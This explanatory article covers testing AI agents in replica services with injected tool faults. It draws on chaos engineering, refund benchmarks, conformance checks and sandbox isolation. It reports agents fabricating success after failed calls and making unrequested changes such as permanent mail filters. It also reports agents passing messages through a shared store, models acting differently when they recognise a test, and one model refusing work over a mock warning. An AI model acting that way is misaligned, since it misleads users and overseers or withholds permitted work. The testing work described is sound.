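# Testing AI agents in replicas of production systems and under injected tool failures

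## What is tested, and where chaos engineering comes from

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Companies now let agents change real records, for instance to refund orders, move appointments or edit code. Before granting that access, developers can run the agent in a replica, an isolated copy or imitation of the services it will use, and deliberately make the replica's tools fail. This method combines two older practices. Software testers have long tried out programs where mistakes do little harm. Chaos engineering, which developed at Netflix from about 2010, involves breaking parts of a running system to find out whether the rest keeps working.

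Much of the test material comes from customer service, where an agent has to talk to people, look things up, follow business rules and change back-end records. A refund, for example, involves all four. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) says this combination made customer service a natural setting for evaluating agents.

### One refund, step by step

A customer of an online shop wants to return a water bottle. The agent must read the order, check the shop's policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. The model only produces text, so to read the order it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness, the software around the model, passes the request to the order service, adds the response to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole history. It also enforces limits, such as a maximum number of steps, and may handle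 some errors itself. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

Testing an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. The review covers coding agents, but a refund agent also has a model and a harness.

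The water bottle example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates a small shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that write to the shop's database and eight that do not. It can read or change the database's current contents, called the state, only through these tools. A second language model plays the customer. In this task she wants to return the bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She will take whichever saves her more money, and the correct answer is the return, worth $54.04.

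An agent that starts with the exchange uses up the order's one permitted change, and none of its tools can restore the better option. Outside a benchmark, an agent often can't recover money that has reached the wrong account or take back a message that the customer has already read, though a person may be able to repair the damage afterwards.

Software blocks some of these mistakes and relies on the model to avoid others. For example, the imitation shop rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but other rules appear only in the policy document. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a run from a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, in which a customer asks for a $989.70 tablet refund to her credit card. The agent agrees, but she had paid with a gift card, and the policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. A check outside the model stopped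 the write and the task ended correctly, but the agent had already promised her the refund. A tester therefore has to check both the final state and what the agent told people. Yao and colleagues count a run as a success only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. As they note, this can still miss a violation, because an agent might issue the right refund without first asking the customer to confirm it.

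### Four places to run the agent

Developers can run the refund agent in four settings, which differ in what they reveal and in how much harm they permit.

| Setting | What answers the refund call | What a test there can reveal | What a wrong refund can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test with canned responses | A fixed reply that the developer wrote | Whether the harness reads the reply correctly and the model's next call is sensible | Nothing, since no record exists to change |
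| Replica | An imitation of the order service with its own data and rules | Effects of a whole sequence of calls, such as a double refund | Nothing outside the replica, provided the isolation holds |
| Staging system | The company's own software on a rehearsal installation | Mismatched versions, missing permissions, real rate limits | Spoil test data, and do real damage if staging shares a payment or mail service with production |
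| Live use | The production service | How the agent does with real customers, data and load | Lose real money |

The main weakness of canned responses is that they don't depend on earlier calls. If the agent issues the same refund twice, it gets the same success message twice, whereas a replica that keeps state would reject the second request or record a double payment. Agents also vary between runs, so a unit test that expects an exact sentence will fail at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. The models are now old (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the newest), and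 Yagubyan ran them at a sampling setting that allows variation, as most products do.

A replica is a kind of sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions should not affect anything outside. It is limited to what its builders thought to copy. A model may also recognise the replica as a test and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

### From Chaos Monkey to a method

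Engineers had been injecting faults into hardware, operating systems and program interfaces well before Netflix began doing it to the service its customers were using. When Netflix moved to rented cloud machines, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down machines at random. John Ciancutti of Netflix, describing the program in December 2010, wrote that a company that does not constantly test its ability to survive failure will probably not survive an unexpected one (quoted in the blog post *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly*, 2010). Netflix (2011) compared the practice to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare has air in it and that you remember how to fit it. Netflix ran Chaos Monkey in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by.

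The same post announced Latency Monkey, which added delays to the traffic between services to imitate a degraded service, one that still answers but slowly or only in part. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that only Chaos Monkey was still in use when he arrived and that Latency Monkey was "too dangerous". Its replacement, Failure Injection Testing, let engineers choose the fault precisely, down to failing the calls between two named services for a single customer account. Current tests of agents resemble Failure Injection Testing much more than Chaos Monkey. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), for example, fails the first call to a tool that the task specifies.

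*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into an experimental method. The method starts from the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally for users. Netflix used the number of video streams that customers start each second. Processor load would be unsuitable because it can rise without any viewer noticing.

Their worked example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the film should start from the beginning, so the hypothesis is that a failure leaves the number of stream starts roughly unchanged. To test this, engineers split a small percentage of users into two groups. They make every bookmarks request fail for the experimental group, leave the control group alone, and compare stream starts. If the groups differ, the engineers have found a weakness. The control group lets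 them distinguish the effect of the fault from a normal drop in viewing.

Choosing a small percentage limits what engineers call the blast radius, the harm an experiment can do if its hypothesis is false. Basiri and colleagues treat this as a precaution and do not list it among their four principles, which are to build a hypothesis around the steady state, vary real-world events, experiment in production, and automate the experiments to run continuously. The March 2019 version of the web page *Principles of Chaos Engineering* adds "Minimize Blast Radius" as a fifth principle.

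Most of this carries over to the refund agent. The steady state becomes the share of refund tasks that end with the database in the correct state and a truthful message. The hypothesis might be that this share stays the same when the policy lookup fails once. The control group is the same set of tasks, run from the same starting state without the fault. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents, as far as its authors know.

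Testing in a replica departs from the third principle, which is to run experiments in production. Basiri and colleagues hold that engineers should do so even where they could copy the entire system, because a copy never reproduces everything. The risk was acceptable at Netflix, where a viewer whose bookmarks request fails spends some seconds searching for the right scene, and engineers can end the experiment early. A wrong refund issued by an agent, however, may be permanent. For agents that write to real records, it seems reasonable to accept a less faithful test first, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement of live behaviour.

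### How often bad error handling caused the disaster

The best-known evidence for testing what software does after an error comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014). They distinguish a fault (the root cause) from an error (the abnormal behaviour it produces) and a failure (a malfunction that users or operators notice). They randomly sampled 198 serious failures from the bug trackers of five widely used data systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). In 48 of these, which they classed as catastrophic, all or most users lost normal access or their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had explicitly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it incorrectly. The same was true of 25% of the other failures.

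Trivial mistakes in error handlers account for 35% of the catastrophic failures. In one case, HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large when the file system returned an error. The handler only logged "split failed", although the record of the old part was already gone and the new parts did not yet exist. The fix was to retry. In another 23% of the failures, any test that ran the handler's faulty lines would have exposed the bug. Together, these two groups make up the 58% of catastrophic failures that, according to the paper, simple testing could have caught.

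The 92% figure is often cited without its context. Basiri and colleagues cite it as a fact about catastrophic system failures in general, but it describes 48 cases in five data systems, 21 of them from HBase. Bug trackers also omit errors that the software handled well, a bias that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The figure shows where these failures came from but does not give the chance that an error handler will fail.

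Yuan and colleagues suggested starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it, rather than injecting faults at random. They judged that a unit test could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures. Developers can test an agent's harness this way because it contains error-handling code. The model has no such code for a failure like a refund service going down, so the only way to learn what it will do is to produce the error and watch.

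### When a model handles the error

Some agent frameworks retry a failed tool automatically. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that otherwise the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation, and the model's next action is the error handling. The right action depends on the message. A "Service unavailable" error may clear on a second attempt, an error about an empty field calls for a corrected request, and a permission error will persist however often the agent retries. They found that five of six open models, of 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although this was the correct response, and one of the five never did. These models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones. The more important finding for a tester is that the same feedback led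 to different actions depending on where in the conversation it appeared.

If the refund call times out, the agent may retry it. When the first request went through before the connection dropped, a retry pays the customer twice, unless the service is idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The agent may instead change its plan and hand the case to a person, or look up the order to check whether the refund went through, which is called reconciliation. It may also tell the customer that the money is on its way without knowing whether it is. Stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact is called fabrication. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar support task, in which the system rejects the agent's attempt to post a reply to a customer, and it would be wrong for the agent to report that the reply was posted.

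An explicit fault, such as a timeout, is visible as a failure. An implicit fault is a response that looks valid but is wrong, stale or incomplete, such as last year's refund policy. Testers also distinguish transient faults, which can clear when the agent retries, from permanent ones, which last for the whole run.

Because the model is probabilistic, one good recovery proves little. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring the proportion of induced failures that the agent handles appropriately, whether by retrying, switching tools or explaining the problem to the user. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. To estimate it for one task, a tester divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways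 to choose any k runs. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^1 is 80% and pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%. On their shop tasks, the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from about 61% on single runs to about 25% at k = 8. If every task had been equally hard for it, the score at k = 8 would have been only about 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, which the average success rate doesn't show.

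### Faults to work around and faults to repair

Some agents have the job of repairing broken systems. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) inject faults into a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, and ask an operations agent to repair them. Fixing the fault is the task in this test, so an agent that leaves it in place has failed. The score gives 20% for detecting the fault, 30% for diagnosing it, 30% for fixing it and 20% for breaking nothing else.

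For the refund agent, the fault is a disturbance. The agent hasn't been asked to repair the order service and usually can't. It succeeds if the customer still gets the right refund, or if it stops and truthfully reports that the refund has not gone through. It also has to notice the fault without warning, whereas an operations agent starts out knowing that something may be wrong. A good score at repairing clusters is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle refunds, even when the injected fault is identical. Language models can also do the engineer's part of the experiment. *ChaosEater* (2025) uses a model to define the steady states for chaos experiments on Kubernetes, where the system being tested is the cluster. The relevant experiments here are those in which a fault disturbs an agent that is working on another task.

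## How a replica of production services is built and checked

A replica has to behave like the real system until the tester injects a fault. If a replica order service already loses refunds, or returns a field that the real one omits, the tester can't tell whether the agent failed because of the injected fault or the accidental one. The steps are much the same in any business: the tester chooses the services, copies their interfaces and error codes, fills them with connected data, adds permissions and rules, runs the agent, compares the records from before and after the run, and resets the replica.

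Two benchmarks document these steps in detail. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) imitates the office services Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) imitates Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Neither handles refunds, but copying a shop's order service raises the same problems.

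### Copying the interface

Builders choose which services to copy based on the tools that the agent will have in production. A refund agent needs at least the order records, the payment service, the policy documents and a way to write to customers. Each service has endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request, and builders rarely copy them all. Li and colleagues implemented all 38 of Calendar's endpoints and 62 of Gmail's 67, but only 45 of Slack's 83. An agent that calls a missing endpoint gets an error that it would not get in production.

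Much of the specification for a replica is public. Pysklo and colleagues derived their database tables from published interface descriptions and the vendors' programming libraries, then wrote a handler for each endpoint. For example, when an agent creates a Slack channel, the handler adds a row to the channels table, adds the creator to the members table, and returns the new channel in the documented format. The agent writes its requests to Slack's usual address, and the software around the agent redirects them to the replica.

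Documentation leaves things out, so the builder also has to compare the replica with the original, which is called conformance testing. Li and colleagues recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts. They compared the replica's responses with the recorded ones at every level of nesting, checking which keys were present, what type each value had, what an empty list looked like and what a write had changed. They wrote 328 automated tests from the comparison and logged 65 surprising behaviours of the real services.

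The comparison exposed 11 recurring classes of bug, all of which were fixed before any agent was tested. The most frequent was that the mock returned a complete record after a write when the real service returned only a few fields. The second most frequent was that the mock returned keys with empty values when the real service left those keys out. Less often, the mock stored constants for values that the real service calculates, or its writes changed the wrong data.

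The most frequent bug would make a refund test too easy. Suppose the real payment service returns only a reference number when the agent requests a refund, while the mock returns the whole order with its new balance. The agent can tell from the mock's response that the refund went through. In production it would need a second call to find out, but an agent that never makes that call still passes the test.

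Pysklo and colleagues sent identical requests to the production service and to their replica, and required the two responses to match in keys, types, pagination and error codes. They also used a language model to send the production service invalid parameters, missing fields and boundary values, to find undocumented errors. This may be the most useful step for fault injection, because how the tested agent recovers depends on the text of the error. If a replica returns the same generic message for every bad request, it tests only how the agent recovers from that message.

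Recorded responses also go out of date. For example, Box added a set of endpoints called Hubs in July 2025, so a replica from before that month would lack them. Li and colleagues captured their responses between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of their test runs, and one command repeats the capture and the checks.

### Data, permissions and rules

The records have to refer to one another. A refund request needs an order, the order needs a customer, and the customer needs a payment method that matches the one on the order. Agent-Diff's database enforces such links, so a message cannot belong to a channel that doesn't exist. The data also has to give the agent chances to make mistakes. Li and colleagues mix the records relevant to a task with many irrelevant ones. In Agent-Diff, language models wrote the task prompts, many of the starting records and the tests for success. Human reviewers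 then checked that each task was possible and that an agent could find every identifier it needed. They also made some tasks harder by removing identifiers or adding similar records.

Li and colleagues criticise earlier office benchmarks for leaving out permissions, such as a file that inherits its access settings from a folder. The replica also has to enforce exactly the same business rules as the production software and leave the rest to the agent. If its order service rejects a second return that the production service would accept, the replica blocks a mistake that would have gone through in production. If it accepts a refund that production would block, the test counts a harm that could not have happened in production.

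### Comparing the records before and after

Each Agent-Diff run gets its own schema, a separate set of tables within one database. The software copies the starting records into it from a template, saves a snapshot, runs the agent, saves another snapshot and deletes the schema. Every run of a task therefore starts with identical records, and parallel runs can't affect one another. Without this reset, a second run might find the refund already paid, which would make pass^k nearly meaningless, and a run with an injected fault would have no fair control.

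Comparing the two snapshots shows which rows the agent added, deleted and changed. Pysklo and colleagues check these changes against assertions that the task's author wrote in advance. Each assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of rows. Under a rule they call a closed-world invariant, every change must either match an assertion or concern a field that the task's author has told the grader to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change, however well it did the rest.

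Suppose the agent handling the return for the customer with the water bottle also cancels another order of hers that has not yet been sent. This second order is invented for illustration.

| Record | Before | After | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, status | Delivered | Return requested | Yes |
| First order, refund | None | $54.04 to the original payment method | Yes |
| Second order, status | Pending | Cancelled | No |

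The agent correctly reports in its last message that a refund of $54.04 is on its way, so a check of the final answer passes. A check that looks only for the expected refund in the database also passes, and only a comparison of all the records finds the cancelled order. τ-bench also compares the whole final database, so Pysklo and colleagues seem to be wrong when they write that it would miss such a change. Their method is more flexible, though, because an assertion can accept any of several wordings in a text field.

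Agents do make unrequested changes of this sort. In one ClawsBench task, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to do a one-time mailbox cleanup, but it created more than 23 permanent filters that would have kept sorting the user's future mail. ClawsBench scores harmful changes separately from success. On its 24 safety tasks, a harmful action earns a negative score, down to −1, and doing nothing earns 0. Of the six models compared on a shared harness, Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate (63% of runs on the ordinary tasks) and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions (23% of runs on the safety tasks). The intervals are wide because there are so few tasks (8% to 40% for the unsafe-action rate), but a single combined score would have hidden this pattern.

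Some faults don't show up in the final tables, such as reading a confidential record, or sharing a file and then withdrawing the permission before the run ends. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which examined what agents disclosed and to whom. They gave a language model the full record of each run and had it answer specific yes-or-no questions. To determine whether any email contained an API key, for example, it checked the arguments of the call that sent the email. This kind of judge covers more than a state comparison does, but it can be wrong. The closed-world rule can be too strict because it fails an agent for a harmless internal note that the task's author didn't foresee.

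### Does only the contract matter to the agent?

Behind Agent-Diff is a general argument for why a replica can stand in for a service whose code nobody outside the vendor has seen. Pysklo and colleagues describe an interface as a function

f : (r, S) → (S′, O)

which takes a request r and the current state S, and gives a new state S′ and an output O. For a refund, r is the request to pay back $54.04, S is the shop's records beforehand, S′ is the records with the refund added, and O is the confirmation. The agent sees only r and O. Let R\* be the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. The replica, written f̂, is equivalent to the original over R\* if f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every request r in R\* and every state S. Pysklo and colleagues argue that this is enough, because from the agent's side the contract defines correct behaviour and the implementation behind it doesn't matter.

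If the replica responded to every request exactly as production would, with the same output and the same resulting state, the agent would succeed equally often in both. When both systems start from the same records and the agent gets the same task, its first request gets the same output from both and leaves both in the same state. The model then sees the same conversation, so it chooses each possible next request with the same probability. The same reasoning applies to every later request until the run ends.

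But agents choose their own requests, and nothing keeps them within R\*. In the main condition of the experiment, the models had no documentation and had to find the endpoints by trial and error. One task required Box's new Hubs feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called Collections instead, got an empty value back and reported that it had finished the job. Interpreting this run requires knowing whether Box itself also returns an empty value for that request. If it returns a clear error, part of the failure is due to the replica. A language model that annotated 3,955 runs found a wrong or irrelevant choice of endpoint in about 10% of them.

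The conformance tests also check less than the equation requires. They compare only the structure of responses, and only in the states the tester set up. Two payment services that both return a number named "refund_total" match in structure even if only one includes the delivery charge. Both O and S′ must be equal, because an error in the new state may not show up until several calls later. Li and colleagues did compare the effects of writes, and wrong effects were one of their 11 classes of bug.

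The function also leaves out time and other people. A real order may leave the warehouse between the agent's lookup and its refund. We can count the clock and the other users as part of S, but then the replica has to imitate them. ClawsBench leaves out rate limits, delays and simultaneous access. Agent-Diff includes rate-limit responses where the documentation describes them, but excludes notifications, analytics and caching as internal effects that the agent can't see. Caching arguably doesn't belong on that list. If a cache serves the old version of the order for a few seconds after the refund, an agent that checks its work in that time will conclude that the refund failed, and may issue it again.

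So the claim holds if its condition is met, and a benchmark can come close to meeting that condition for routine requests to create, read and change records. The claim is weakest for failure tests, which rely on it most, because an agent in difficulty tries unusual requests and many failures depend on timing.

### Where the content comes from

An interface gives an agent little to do without a believable simulated company behind it. Builders have created these companies in three ways: writing them by hand, generating them with a program, and having a language model make up each response when the agent sends a request.

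TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, is the best-known hand-built example. It simulates a small software firm with four real applications that run on the tester's own machines: GitLab for code, Plane for project management, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files. Language models play the agent's colleagues. Using real applications avoids most of the conformance problem, because their behaviour doesn't have to be imitated. But building the benchmark is laborious, since people have to write each task and the script that grades it. The typical error is making the firm too small and its software too simple.

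Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) made that criticism in *TheMCPCompany* and added Microsoft's live cloud platform, Azure, to the same firm. Azure supplied 16,837 of the resulting 18,505 tools. On the original benchmark's tasks, GPT-5 did nearly as well when it had to search for its tools as when the testers gave it the right ones. On the most complex Azure tasks, such as repairing a broken web application, even the strongest models of the time failed almost completely. There were only seven of these tasks, and the researchers meant them to be hard, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the environment. It is still a reason not to assume that a good score in a small imitation will carry over to a large production system. Azure charges for developing and troubleshooting all the tasks came to less than one dollar, but testers have much less control over a live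 platform than over a replica.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate a synthetic company. The program takes an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of applications and a random seed, and produces staff, customers, sales, support tickets and recorded calls that all refer to one another. Simulators of up to 66 products then present this company's data, each in its own product's format, so the sales and support systems show the same customers. Generating another company takes little more than changing the seed. The authors work for Eon, which supplies these environments to clients.

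The main advantage is that the program computes the answer to every question from the finished records, so nobody has to maintain an answer key by hand. But a computed answer can be correct even when the agent's tools don't provide the data needed to find it. One early question required the agent to match recorded calls to contacts through an internal identifier that was in the stored data but that the call system never shows to its users. Gruenbaum and colleagues now read every audited fact back through the same tools the agent has, and reject a question if the tools don't return the value.

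Generated data tends to be too regular. Customers get names like Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, every account has the same number of contacts, and events occur at fixed intervals. Gruenbaum and colleagues built a scorecard for realism and a detector for such patterns, then revised the generator where the results were worst. Across 23 companies, the mean score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100, and the share of records that the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero. The vendor wrote the generator, the scorecard and the detector, and drew many of the scorecard's targets from its own operational data. The figures therefore show that the developers removed the faults they were looking for. Testing with a held-out seed can reveal tuning to particular companies, but not faults that nobody thought to measure. Gruenbaum and colleagues also concede that template text can only be made so realistic and that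 a stronger detector might still identify it.

A more basic limit for the refund agent is that the data is read-only. The agent can look up the order and find the policy, and a test can detect an attempted write, which the environment refuses. But the agent can't issue a refund, so there is no changed state to compare. The published comparison of models covers only question answering. Nine models each answered 33 questions three times, with accuracy between 42.4% and 76.8%, and only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. No model found the median time to resolve a support ticket. Because a median depends on every ticket, the limits of 40 tool calls and 8,000 characters per response may explain this as much as the models' abilities do. Running all 891 attempts cost $343.27 in model fees at list price.

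The replica that takes the least work to build uses a language model to simulate the tools. In ToolEmu (2023), the model reads the agent's request and writes a plausible response, which let ToolEmu cover 311 tools without programming any of the services. Running the tests takes more computation, since every tool call needs a second model. The typical error is inconsistency. No table stores the customer's balance, so the model has only the conversation to go by and can report one balance now and another later. This is a serious defect in a test of failures, because each inconsistency is an implicit fault that the tester did not inject and may not notice.

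Newer designs add ordinary code around the model or replace the model with code. *Gecko* (2026) checks the arguments of each call before responding and keeps a running estimate of the state. In *ParaAgent* (2026), rules reject invalid requests and inject errors such as rate limits. A model trained on about 242,000 real requests and responses answers the valid requests, and a cache stores the answers for reuse. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a model for everything, but it lists several projects that instead generate executable code and a local database. Most of this work is meant for training agents, where covering thousands of tools may matter more than reproducing each one exactly.

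The older approach is still used for evaluation, though. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has a language model imitate 281 tools from a production catalogue, guided by their specifications and records of real calls. The paper rules out the live tools because they have rate limits, could change real customers' data and often have no isolated test version. These are good reasons to avoid production, but not to choose a model over a database. For an agent that moves money, code with stored records seems the better choice wherever there are resources to write it.

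### Faithful responses and faithful scores

A replica can be faithful in its responses or in its scores. Its responses are faithful if it replies to each request as production would in the same state. Its scores are faithful if an agent that succeeds in 60% of refund tasks in the replica would also succeed in about 60% of them in production. Unless the replica meets the full equivalence that Pysklo and colleagues define, faithful responses don't guarantee faithful scores, and nobody can tell from a list of discrepancies which ones will affect the scores.

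The mock services in ClawsBench printed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4, running in a harness called OpenClaw, refused to proceed because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. The same model in OpenAI's Codex harness saw the warning and carried on. Other discrepancies between the mock and real services may have no effect. Li and colleagues say they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores, so it is unclear how much their careful conformance work affected the scores.

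Most of the published checks concern responses, including those in ClawsBench and Agent-Diff, although Pysklo and colleagues hypothesize that their replicas are close enough to give representative scores. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools for the office suite Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. It first reconstructs the state in which each real call took place, so that differences in the data aren't mistaken for differences in the tool. On two measures of textual similarity, its simulated responses scored roughly three times as high as those of a baseline, which gave generic error messages where the real server returns specific codes. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, since "refund approved" and "refund not approved" share most of their words. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators. It gives the model a state and an action, and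 compares the predicted new state and output with those that a program computed. This tests f̂ directly, but against another simulated environment rather than a production service. Gruenbaum and colleagues instead tested whether the data looks real and whether the answers are reachable.

The closest thing to a test of scores is a comparison by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Baek and colleagues ran the same 12 scenarios with the same three unnamed models in two environments that the institutes had built independently. In one scenario, the agent processes a refund for a customer whose account carries an internal risk flag. The flag changes the procedure, and the agent must not reveal it. Each institute wrote six of the scenarios, and each model ran every scenario ten times in each environment. The figures below are the percentage of runs that met every criterion for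 both correctness and safe data handling.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and both environments rank the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. In the sixth pair, model B on Singapore's scenarios, the gap is 23 points. Almost all of that gap comes from correctness, since the model handled data safely in at least 98% of runs in both environments. There are six scenarios with ten runs each, so if one scenario goes from always passing to always failing, the figure moves by 17 points. A difference in how the two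 teams built a single scenario could therefore account for most of the gap.

The institutes used different harnesses as well as different tools, and they also differed in how long they let a run go on and how they connected the agent to its simulated user. Singapore's figures for the Korean scenarios leave out 17 runs that hit the length limit. Neither environment was a production system, although the Korean one used a real Slack workspace. The experiment therefore suggests how much results can differ between two competent builds of the same test. The ranking of the models was more consistent between the builds than their scores were.

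A company with a staging system could measure more directly how faithful the replica's scores are. It would load the same orders into the replica and staging, with payments in test mode, and run the same refund tasks in both, using the same harness and limits. It would then compare the success rates for each task. Differences would help identify the parts of the replica that need work.

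## How test actions are kept away from real systems

A replica protects customers only if the agent's requests stay inside it. Suppose a developer copies a shop's order service but leaves the address and key of the live payment service in a settings file. Every test refund then pays out real money, even though the agent followed its instructions. Testers therefore use several layers of isolation, so that if one fails, another can still protect customers.

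### What each layer stops

The innermost layer surrounds the programs that the agent runs. It matters most for agents that write code or operate a browser, and less for a refund agent that can only call a fixed set of tools. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine. The program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel handles most of the program's requests itself and passes only a restricted set to the host. A small virtual machine boots its own complete kernel. A program that takes over this kernel still has to get through the layer that separates virtual machines from the host. The stronger options run somewhat slower or use more memory, which adds up over thousands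 of runs.

An agent inside a virtual machine can still email a customer if the machine can reach a mail server. Network rules can block that route. The safest starting point is to deny all outgoing traffic and then permit only named exceptions, listed in an allowlist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to do this for cybersecurity tests, allowing a connection only to the model and keeping the keys for that connection outside the environment. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes a similar arrangement for AI scans of Chrome's source code. The machines have no general internet access, and software intercepts every network request and checks both the program that sent it and its destination against a strict allowlist. Each exception is still a possible way out, because the permitted service may have wider access than the sandbox.

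Test-only credentials limit the damage if a request reaches production anyway. Payment companies commonly issue separate keys for a test mode, and a test key can't move money. A tester can also keep keys away from the agent by having a program outside the sandbox add them to approved requests.

Fake endpoints replace services whose effects nobody can undo. A dummy mail server accepts the agent's message and stores it for the grader, but delivers nothing. A dummy payment service records the charge and returns a confirmation. The customers' email addresses should also be fake, since records copied from production may contain real people's addresses. Internet standards reserve name endings such as .test and .invalid, which nobody can register, so mail to addresses that use them can't be delivered.

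After each run, the tester destroys the environment and builds the next one from a clean copy. Resetting the records keeps runs comparable, but destroying the environment also removes files, background programs and passwords that the agent left behind. It doesn't clean a service that several runs share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately left one another messages in a shared store of software packages. The messages stayed until engineers rebuilt the store, and the agents then began leaving messages again.

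### Real addresses without the real web

Isolation makes a test less realistic. A customer whose email address ends in .test is obviously fake, and an agent that normally works with a dozen connected services may behave differently when most of them are missing. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This argument is much weaker for a refund agent, which needs only a convincing order service and somewhere to send its messages, than for an agent that operates a web browser, whose users may send it to any site.

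Google tests Chrome's auto browse feature, an agent that visits sites and fills in forms for the user. Its engineers considered the public web unsuitable for these tests because it changes constantly, so no two runs would be alike, and because the agent could do harm there. They also couldn't give imitation sites obvious test addresses, because models recognise those as signs of a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the agent can use a real address without reaching the real site.

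In one of Google's examples, a user asks the agent to open their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast. The user gives no address, so the model has to infer www.youtube.com. Chrome, running without a visible window inside a gVisor sandbox, tries to load that page. The sandbox captures the connection before it can reach the internet, including the outside DNS servers that translate site names into numeric addresses. It then passes the connection to a local proxy, a program that returns a generated site instead of the real YouTube.

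Chrome would normally reject this answer. On a secure connection, a site has to prove its identity with a certificate. The browser accepts the certificate only if its signatures lead back to an authority the browser trusts. This check is designed to stop this kind of interception. Switching to an unencrypted connection wouldn't help, because Chrome would mark the page as not secure.

Google creates its own certificate authority, called a root, and installs it in the sandboxed Chrome when the sandbox starts. The proxy then issues a certificate for www.youtube.com on the spot, with signatures that lead back to this root, so Chrome accepts it and the page loads normally. Ordinary copies of Chrome don't trust the root, so the certificate is useless outside the sandbox. To deceive a real user in the same way, someone would first need administrative control of that user's computer.

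Agent-Diff's redirection of requests for Slack works on the same principle, but Mirror Dimension has to cover any site that the agent might open. Using real addresses is also risky because the agent would reach the real site if the sandbox failed to capture a connection, whereas an invented address would fail to load. The sandbox therefore has to capture every connection, and a second rule that blocks outgoing traffic would be a sensible precaution.

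### How agents build the imitation sites

The proxy serves simulated websites. Google mentions thousands of them in one place and hundreds of interactive pages in another, including shops, social media feeds and recipe collections. A person defines the paths a user might take through a site, and three kinds of AI agent build the site.

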